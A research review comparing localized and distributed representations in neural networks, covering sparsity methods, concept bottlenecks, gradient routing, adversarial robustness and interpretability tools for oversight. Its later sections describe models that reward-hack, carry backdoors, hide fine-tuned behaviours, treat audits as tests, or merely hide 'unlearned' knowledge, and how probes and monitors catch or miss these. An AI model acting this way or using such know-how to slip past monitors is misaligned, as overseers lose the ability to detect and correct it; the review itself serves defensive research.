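Diederich recommends the setting of 0.6 because it matches the distributed model's performance. But at that setting, attention is hardly more concentrated than without any penalty. Even at the highest setting, attention covers the equivalent of 41 tokens, far more than the five in a block. The perplexities are also suspiciously low for such a small model, which correctly predicted about 85 percent of next words at its best settings. Its input during the test may have included some of the words it was supposed to predict. Diederich trained a separate model for each perplexity in the table, so these results don't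 show that users can change the setting after training.

In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025), Diederich fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on a book about AI. This version penalizes attention between different blocks directly and places block boundaries where the meaning of neighbouring tokens changes. The penalty can also increase from layer to layer:

*λ*(layer) = *λ*ₘₐₓ × (layer/11)⁵

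Halfway through the model, at layer 6, the penalty is 5 percent of its maximum. This schedule raised perplexity by 4 percent, compared with 22 percent for a constant penalty. With fixed blocks of five tokens, perplexity was about 6.6 times that of the unpenalized model. But the version that raised perplexity least again changed attention little, with an average entropy of 2.43 bits against 2.42 without a penalty.

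Even if the dial worked perfectly, it would not produce a localist representation as most researchers define it, because it controls which tokens a head takes information from, not what each unit stands for. A head could attend only to the words "safety alert" and still represent their meaning as a pattern over hundreds of numbers.

Other researchers have restricted attention without claiming to make it localist. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and others, who fine-tuned a trained language model so that each head attended only to particular tokens. The model's performance stayed close to that of the original, and it became easier to trace how features influence one another.

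### Choosing where a concept goes

All the methods so far leave the network to determine which concepts get units. A concept bottleneck instead gives each concept on a chosen list its own unit. The network first predicts the concepts and then uses them to produce its answer:

input → concepts → output

Training needs examples with labelled concepts and penalizes errors in predicting both the concepts and the answer. Researchers first used the method for images and tables of data, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build language models around concepts.

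No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs, so some models add an unlabelled channel. The network might then put information about the labelled concepts in that channel too. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that uses adversarial training to remove this information from the channel. Another design represents each concept with a short vector instead of a single number, so that the concept can express different senses of a word. A method called codebook features needs no labels and makes the network approximate its internal states with a few entries from a list learned during training.

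The largest example so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it at Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. They thus answered the old question of what counts as one thing by choosing the concepts in advance.

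Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the transformer and the final step that chooses words. It rewrites the transformer's output as a sum of labelled concepts, further concepts that the model discovered during training, and a remainder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* puts the number of discovered concepts at about 100,000. Since the final step is linear, the score for any word splits exactly into three parts:

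score = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

A score of 9 for "aspirin", for example, might include 5 points from a labelled concept for medication, 3 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module supplies over 84 percent of the contribution to each token, and that removing the remainder has little effect on several benchmarks. These figures combine labelled and discovered concepts, so they don't show how much the model relies on the concepts people chose.

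The module accounts for 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average for similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models got larger.

This is impressive at such a size. But because the bottleneck comes at the end of the model, it shows which concepts raised a word's score, and not how the transformer below it computed them. That transformer's representations may be as distributed as any other's.

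Gradient routing works on a larger scale and assigns whole areas of knowledge to separate parts of a network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to each MLP, one for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of each layer is

**h**ₒᵤₜ = Σ *mᵢ* *Eᵢ*(**h**ᵢₙ)

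where *E*₁ is the main MLP, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on.

During training, the label on the data determines which weights change. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and learns from every batch, while the main part of the model learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). The main part also trains on general text, sometimes with a random module on so that the main part works with or without one. After training, a developer can remove the model's specialist knowledge of virology by switching off the virology module.

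The researchers compared this with a more compute-intensive method, which trains a separate model for each combination of subjects and leaves out the unwanted data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories with four assigned topics, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, and the separately trained models scored 0.96. On one topic with its module off, the modular model scored 0.61, and the model trained without that topic's data scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because general knowledge of language helps with any topic.

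Gradient routing had a clear advantage when half of the data had no labels. A model trained with it scored 0.60 on subjects it was not supposed to know, compared with 0.85 when only the labelled data was left out. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has begun to specialize, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

The method matched separately trained models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Training took no more computing power than training one ordinary model, and running the result used at most 10 percent more active MLP parameters. The researchers don't know how later training, such as learning to follow instructions, would affect the separation. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

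In Plaut and McClelland's terms, gradient routing localizes knowledge but not activity. A developer can switch off the virology module to find out what depends on it, but the individual neurons inside it may still have no clear meaning.

Roland and colleagues note that, without labels, the routers in mixture-of-experts models do not reliably separate subjects, and Korznikov and colleagues add that the active units in these models remain polysemantic. Developers often train routers to use all experts about equally, but *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) argues that balanced use is not the same as specialization. It proposes an extra training objective that leads the router to group examples that call for similar changes to an expert's weights. This would give each expert a more consistent task, but nobody would have chosen that task in advance.

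The table compares the main methods. The costs are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured them in different ways.

| Method | What it localizes | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Some features, in single neurons | 50 billion parameters | Little or none with extra normalization; otherwise like a model 30–50% smaller |
| TopK activations | Most features, in single neurons | 5 layers, about 42 million MLP weights | 8 times as many MLP neurons for the same loss |
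| Sparse weights | Simple behaviors, in small circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computing power |
| Locality dial | Attention, on blocks of tokens | 124 million parameters | Perplexity 4–22% higher; 6.6 times as high with fixed blocks |
| Concept bottleneck | Listed concepts, in units near the output | 8 billion parameters | 4% of parameters; benchmark scores within about 10% of models trained with more computing power |
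| Gradient routing | Subject knowledge, in removable modules | 5 billion parameters | No extra training compute; up to 10% more active MLP parameters |

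## Do the predicted costs in capability and robustness appear?

If the older arguments about localist and distributed codes are right, a network that developers push toward localized codes should need more units or have a higher loss, because each unit would serve fewer concepts. It should also generalize less well from one item to similar ones, and the failure of a single unit should do more damage unless the unit has copies. In return, new learning should disturb old knowledge less, and several items could be active at once without being confused. Experiments on artificial networks support the prediction about capacity but often contradict the ones about generalization and robustness.

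### More units or a higher loss

Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer needed eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss, which fits the prediction about capacity. Liu and colleagues used the toy model described earlier to study a similar trade-off in layer width. They kept superposition weak with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each training step, and made it strong with a rule that pushed the length of every feature's direction toward 1. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss.

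With little superposition, almost all the error comes from features that the network leaves out:

loss ≈ 4/3 × (sum of the frequencies of the missing features)

The factor of 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. For an example from language, suppose that a token's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, which is roughly true of real text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a layer's dimensions represented only the most common tokens, doubling its width from 4,096 to 8,192 would reduce the toy model's loss by 20 percent. With strong superposition, doubling the width would halve the loss.

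Real models behave more like the case with strong superposition. Liu and colleagues also used published results for Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind, to calculate that the part of its loss that depends on size is inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.88. Giving each token its own dimension would require a residual stream 31 times as wide as that of Llama 3 8B. If the weight matrices grew that much in both directions, they would have nearly 1,000 times as many weights.

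The direct comparison between strong and weak superposition comes only from the toy model, so it doesn't show how much higher a language model's loss would be with less overlap. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest encouraging superposition, so that small models can match larger ones. That would probably make the residual stream harder to read. They also note that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in other ways, such as how well they reason.

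Some of the extra computation that localized codes need comes from hardware that can't take advantage of sparsity. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons that read a residual stream of 256 numbers, so computing their inputs takes roughly 8,192 × 256, or 2.1 million, multiplications per token. Only eight neurons stay active, so writing their outputs takes just 8 × 256 = 2,048 multiplications on hardware that skips the zeros. On hardware that doesn't, it takes another 2.1 million, for a total of about 4.2 million. The ordinary model with the same loss has 1,024 neurons per layer and needs about 0.5 million multiplications in total.

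The sparse layer therefore takes eight times as much computation on ordinary hardware, and still four times as much on hardware that skips inactive neurons perfectly. Most of the remaining computation goes to finding the eight most active neurons, and a way to guess them in advance with little computation could reduce it.

Hardware probably accounts for much of the extra computing power that sparse weights require. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a processor designed for full matrices does about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. This could explain most of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power that Gao and colleagues reported. Better hardware would not change their other finding that, with the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse.

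### Does selectivity make networks generalize worse?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers benefit from selective units. For each hidden unit, they found the class of image that produced the highest average response and calculated

selectivity = (response to that class − response to the other classes) / (response to that class + response to the other classes)

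A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then included the average score in the training objective:

loss = classification error − *α* × average selectivity

A positive *α* rewards selective units, and a negative one penalizes them. The researchers applied this to every layer except the output, which must be selective for the network to classify anything.

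| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Increased with a strong reward (*α* = 5) | Fell to about 25% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5-fold | No change |
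| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether networks penalized for selectivity had moved it from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and found these were less selective too.

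The results seem to confirm that localized codes generalize worse, but the selectivity score is a poor measure of whether a unit is readable because, in Plaut and McClelland's terms, it reflects sparsity and ignores perplexity. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that responded equally to all six animals and to no vehicles would have an obvious meaning but score only 0.29, while a unit that responded equally to frogs, ships and trucks would score 0.64 despite being much harder to explain.

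The reward also did not produce a sparse code. Most units were still active for at least 80 percent of images after the reward had clearly reduced accuracy. The experiment does show that making every hidden layer sort images by their final class is harmful. This makes sense because early layers need features that many classes share, such as edges and textures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, got a different result when they constrained only the features given to the classifier. They trained networks on unlabelled images with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. In one version, they prevented the final features from going below zero, which makes the features sparse and makes most of them respond almost exclusively to one class. In another, they applied a sparse autoencoder to the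 features of an ordinary network. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them with some of the labels deliberately made wrong. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

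A classifier can still learn when 90 percent of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread across 99 classes and the right label is 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. With correct labels, the more localized features performed almost as well as the ordinary ones. The biggest loss was 1.7 points, for the non-negative features on another set of images.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks on a tenth of the labelled images. Keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy on new images by 3.9 points, even though the network fitted its training images less closely. The older argument implies the opposite result. Accuracy probably rose because a localized layer can generalize through the distributed patterns in the layers below it, as Page argued for localist models in general.

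The older prediction is more accurate when units stand for the wrong things. Bowers describes a network that recognizes COW from three units, which stand for C in position 1, O in position 2 and W in position 3. It can't recognize COW in PINKCOW, because the same letters in positions 5 to 7 activate different units. In this code, C in position 1 is no more similar to C in position 5 than to X. The problem becomes solvable if each letter has a unit that responds to it in any position, and that code is also localist.

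Distributed hidden layers don't necessarily overcome this kind of limitation. Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network recalled lists of six letters well, although more than 99.9 percent of the lists were new to it. But when other researchers excluded a letter from one position during training, the network did poorly on lists with that letter in that position.

### What happens when units fail?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested how well image classifiers withstand the loss of units. They trained some networks on correctly labeled images and others on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. They then switched off more and more units in random order. The networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than the others.

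Networks that generalized badly for other reasons were also less robust to the loss of units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct data, the five that generalized best withstood this loss better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks, resistance to damage predicted accuracy on new images with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

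These results show that reliance on a few units is correlated with poor generalization, but not that localized codes cause the reliance or the poor generalization. The memorizing networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all their units at once, which doesn't target individual units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so any damage is more likely to affect something important. That could happen whether the code is localized or distributed.

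A more direct test is whether removing selective units does more damage than removing others. In a network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.10). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective units did less damage on average (a correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. Leavitt and Morcos point out that copies of a unit could hide its importance in such tests.

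Morcos and colleagues found signs of copying in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels tolerated losing units up to about the share used in training, but quickly lost accuracy beyond that. They could have done this by storing just enough copies of what they had memorized. Some of the groups of language model neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied also still worked after losing one neuron, while others did not.

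### Ordinary noise and deliberate attacks

A network's inputs can also be noisy or misleading. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compared the effects of ordinary corruption, such as blur, with those of adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone who knows a network's weights changes an image very slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible.

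Penalizing selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5 to 17 percent and helped with all 15 kinds of corruption. Rewarding selectivity made no difference or did harm. However, networks with more selective units withstood strong adversarial attacks better, although their lower accuracy on unaltered images outweighed this advantage when attacks were very weak.

Training for robustness also changed selectivity. A method that improves resistance to corruption lowered it, while training on attacks raised it. The researchers found that units in less selective networks react to small changes more consistently from one image to the next, so an attacker can exploit more units at once.

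Superposition may explain more precisely why shared units help attackers. Suppose that a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with their directions spread as evenly as possible, and that a later unit estimates one feature by measuring its overlap with the layer's state. The squares of that feature's overlaps with all 100 features, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5, so the other 99 account for 4. An attacker can leave the feature alone and change the other 99 in proportion to their overlaps with it. If this change has a Euclidean length of 0.25, the estimate shifts by 0.25 × √4 = 0.5, which is halfway from off to on, even though the typical change to each of the 99 features is only 0.025.

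Random noise of the same length would typically shift the estimate by just 0.05, because most of its effects would cancel out. A distributed code can therefore be robust to ordinary noise but vulnerable to an attack. If each feature had its own dimension, changing the other dimensions would not affect the estimate.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with a toy network of the same dimensions. They trained 30 versions on features of different sparsity, which changes how much superposition the network develops. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped for a while when networks began storing features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The arrangement of the features therefore matters as well as their number. Superposition decreased when they trained networks on attacks.

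For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on attacks of different strengths. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In a separate test, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if the attack worked by activating many overlapping features.

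The better reconstructions may not mean that the features overlapped less, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier studies in which training on attacks made representations lower-dimensional. An autoencoder would then have less to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped as much as before.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap more directly. They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour, and forced the information through a narrow layer. If **w**ₐ and **w**ᵦ are the directions of the true class and the class the attacker wants, the best change to the input is proportional to

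*W*ᵀ(**w**ᵦ − **w**ₐ)

where *W* is the matrix that compresses the input. A standard search for attacks found changes very close to this, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. This is partly because, in this task, an attack without overlap to exploit can change the network's answer only by changing which class really has the most evidence, which makes the new answer correct.

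The overlaps also help explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another. When patterns in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98 percent of attacks transferred between them. When the data allowed the arrangements to vary freely, only 5 percent transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues next varied the width of the layer before the output in transformers that classify images. With two dimensions for the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the true and target ones, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so they must have exploited other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues stress that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

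Weight decay had opposite effects in two of these studies. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, it reduced superposition because the network could leave out rare features. In Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These classifiers couldn't leave out any of their ten classes, so fitting the classes into fewer dimensions made them overlap. A general method for simplifying a network could therefore make its code either more or less localized.

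The evidence on ordinary noise also conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that their more localized features resisted noisy images better than ordinary features, and that the advantage grew with the noise. Leavitt and Morcos found the opposite for selective units. A likely reason for the difference is that Leavitt and Morcos changed every hidden layer, including the early ones that noise reaches first, while Zhang and colleagues' sparse autoencoder left those layers unchanged. It kept only the strongest features at the end of the network, which may have removed some of the noise.

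A readable network can also fail for reasons unrelated to shared units. One of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models determines how many brackets should close a Python list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The average is weaker in a longer list, so the model fails to close nested lists correctly. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

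Apart from this example, all these robustness tests used toy networks or image classifiers, where an attacker can slightly change every number in the input. Someone attacking a language model usually has to choose words instead, and it is less clear how easily words can produce the right combination of small changes inside the model.

### Forgetting and confusion

Sparse codes should reduce forgetting because new items change fewer of the weights that old ones use. If each item activates five out of 100 units at random, a given unit has a 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, chance of being active for none of the next 20 items. If each item activates 50 units, that chance is less than one in a million. But even with five active units, it falls to 0.6 percent after 100 new items. This helps explain why French's sparser networks kept their old knowledge only as long as there were not too many patterns. A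 language model trains on so many tokens that even a very sparse one will reuse most of its units many times.

Zhang and colleagues report preliminary evidence from Llama 2 7B, a language model already trained to behave as a chat assistant. Further training on a narrow task can weaken such behavior. LoRA, a common training method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Zhang and colleagues made this correction sparse and found that the model kept more of its earlier training and did better on the new tasks. This fits the prediction, although they made only the correction sparse, not the model's existing representations.

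Whether localized codes help with several items at once depends on having enough units. The recurrent networks described earlier developed letter units when they had to remember lists from a large vocabulary, which suggests that such units helped. Liu and colleagues' toy model gives a less favourable result for layers of a fixed width. Increasing the average number of active features raised the loss in roughly the same proportion, whatever the amount of superposition. The loss rises with superposition because the active features interfere with one another more, and without it because the features that the layer leaves out occur more often.

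The table compares the predictions with the results. Hardware affects mainly the first cost, since the others would be the same on any processor.

| Prediction for localized codes | Result | Largest networks in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| More units or a higher loss | Borne out | Small language models for enforced sparsity; about 70 billion parameters for the link between width and loss |
| Weaker generalization | Borne out when every layer has to be selective for classes; contradicted when only the final features are sparse | Image classifiers |
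| More damage when one unit fails | Not borne out for selective units in image classifiers; varies in language models, probably with the number of copies | 8 billion parameters |
| More errors with ordinary noise | Conflicting | Image classifiers |
| More errors under deliberate attack | Contradicted, since selectivity and less overlap usually help | Image classifiers |
| Less forgetting | Borne out in small networks; preliminary support from sparse fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters |
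| Less confusion between items | Borne out where there are enough units | Small recurrent networks |

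## Would localized representations help people oversee a model?

Overseers can already read distributed codes with trained tools such as sparse autoencoders, so localized codes are worth their drawbacks only if their readable neurons do something those tools can't, or do the same job with less work. Whether they do depends on the task. An overseer may want to detect harmful text or a harmful thought, steer a model's behavior, find out what fine-tuning changed, remove dangerous knowledge or rule a behavior out.

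### Detecting harmful text and hidden thoughts

For detection, the main rival to a readable neuron is the linear probe. To build one, researchers run the model on passages that people have labeled as harmful or harmless and record its activations **x**. They then find weights **w** and a constant *b* for which

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

is positive for the harmful passages and negative for the others. It makes no difference whether the model has one neuron for harm or spreads it over thousands. A probe that reads a layer's neurons could even put all its weight on one of them, so with enough good labels it should do at least as well as the best single neuron in that layer.

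Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons can work as detectors without labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings of what the neuron adds. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Arora and colleagues note that methods that use labels often outperform sparse autoencoders too.

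A localized code should help most when labels are scarce. Suppose one of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B responds to every example of some new kind of harm and to nothing else, while each of the others responds to any given passage with probability one half. Thirty labeled passages are then enough to find it, because the expected number of other neurons that match all 30 labels by chance is 458,752/2³⁰, or about 0.0004. A probe on the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream can usually fit any set of labels on 4,000 passages, so it needs many more examples or a constraint that keeps it from fitting noise. Few real concepts match one neuron this neatly, which is probably why probes tend to do better when labels are available.

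With only ten labels, 448 of the other neurons would match by luck, and some of them would probably have plausible descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is about false discoveries of this kind. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because it tested many places without allowing for chance matches. Similarly, when BERT, an early language model, had random weights, a probe on its activations could still predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomized copy of a network and trust only results that clearly exceed the copy's.

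A detector can also pick up the wrong property. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe requests on XSTest, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words. The probes scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 88 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote in a different way, the probes did so 67 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they had partly learned to detect how a request sounds.

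A neuron that responds to any mention of weapons would make the same mistakes. But an overseer would notice the problem from the neuron's description, which they couldn't do from a list of 4,096 probe weights.

One way to detect a model's own state instead of the topic is to label examples by what the model does. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) does this with models that process both images and text, looking for neurons that distinguish harmful requests the model refused from safe requests it answered. These labels don't fully separate state from topic, because all the refused examples are harmful and all the answered ones are safe. A neuron that responds to weapons could still be selected. It is therefore essential to follow with activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into another and check whether the model's behavior changes.

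Probes can also detect misbehavior that isn't tied to a particular topic. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended, such as by cheating on a test. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model works. These probes don't require the model to have a neuron for cheating.

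### What developers used in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on decomposing models into parts that people could fully understand. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more effort into monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehavior. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less and less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

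So far, Anthropic has mostly used tools that read distributed codes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company examined Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders before releasing it. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so.

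Anthropic also published a wide-ranging alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic found features including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and estimated which features affected the model's output.

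An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness affected an actual choice. Forty-three percent of transcripts scored that high, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that information, an overseer can't tell whether the model would behave worse outside a test.

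The tools cited for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview read whole activation vectors, or directions in them, rather than single neurons. So distributed codes haven't prevented developers from finding things that a model's output leaves out. But like other trained tools, these only approximate the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their findings with independent methods. An overseer can read a neuron's activation without such an approximation, but still has to test the description of the neuron.

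### Steering

An overseer can also change what a model does by adding a direction **v** to its residual stream:

new state = old state + *c* × **v**

The number *c* sets the strength of the push. Researchers usually learn **v** from examples. Shone and Dunlap instead used the fixed vector that a neuron adds, and found that it steered models about as well as trained methods did. They think of a neuron as a steering vector with a gate, because the model adds the vector only in contexts that activate the neuron.

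Neurons have an advantage over probes here because a neuron has one set of weights for reading and another for writing, and an overseer can examine both before using it. A probe gives only a direction for reading, and a direction that detects something doesn't necessarily control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the direction of a probe based on Anthropic's earlier work on backdoored models worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor doesn't normally know the trigger.

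The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how much one neuron can change a model's output. It records Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 neurons is pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

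At full strength, these pushes added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical state of the residual stream. If that vector is at right angles to the original state, the new state points more in the neuron's direction than in the direction the prompt produced. The smallpox reply is therefore some evidence of what the neuron's vector makes later layers do, but not evidence that the neuron normally influences how the model describes itself. Merely processing the prompts in different batches also changed about a third of the replies under strong pushes.

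### Finding what fine-tuning changed

The case for readable neurons is stronger in audits of fine-tuned models, because an auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison in models that researchers had deliberately given unwanted behaviors. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more generally, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neurons for their existing functions, so a neuron's description from the original model can still help explain the fine-tuned one.

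凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from a blind test of this approach. Shone and Dunlap assembled 68 models altered with LoRA, 58 with a hidden behavior and ten without. One brought up Israeli cuisine only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in the output. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models with hidden behaviors three times with each set of tools, making 174 audits per set.

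| Auditor's tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Neuron readings added 14 percentage points, or about 24 audits, and the auditor that had them identified the cuisine behavior all three times. But the bigger improvement, 21 points, came from directions that can involve any number of neurons. The percentages exclude the ten clean models, so they don't measure false alarms. The judge was also Claude Opus 5.5, and it had descriptions of what each model had learned, which nobody would have in a real investigation.

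The method also needs the original model for comparison, and it can't expose behavior that predates fine-tuning. Distributed tools can help auditors too. On another benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the alternatives, even without access to the altered model's training data. The two tests differ too much to show which approach is better.

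### Removing knowledge

If every dangerous fact had its own neuron, a developer could delete the fact by deleting the neuron. Facts in ordinary models are more spread out. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact. After they altered the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model still had enough related information to give a plausible wrong answer, replacing García Márquez with Borges, another Latin American author.

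Developers therefore use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models trained this way to forget cybersecurity. On the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of these models scored close to 25 percent, the level of guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, rather than to the letters A to D. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

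Unlearning had hidden the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, including the ones that looked most successful on the usual test, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal computation, much as a trigger sets off a backdoor. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppressed it. Some neurons that respond to all text became 3 to 50 times as active after unlearning, and one method made them hundreds of times as active. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their original state was enough to make some of the right answers rank first again.

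Besides single neurons, a direction in the model's activity was useful. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activity in one direction whenever the model read a cybersecurity question. When the researchers removed that direction, the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

In these models, suppression was more localized than the knowledge. One direction or a few dozen neurons could hide answers to many questions, while erasing a single fact could involve changing hundreds of neurons. Hiding knowledge therefore requires a smaller change to the model than erasing it, which may help explain why unlearning so often hides it.

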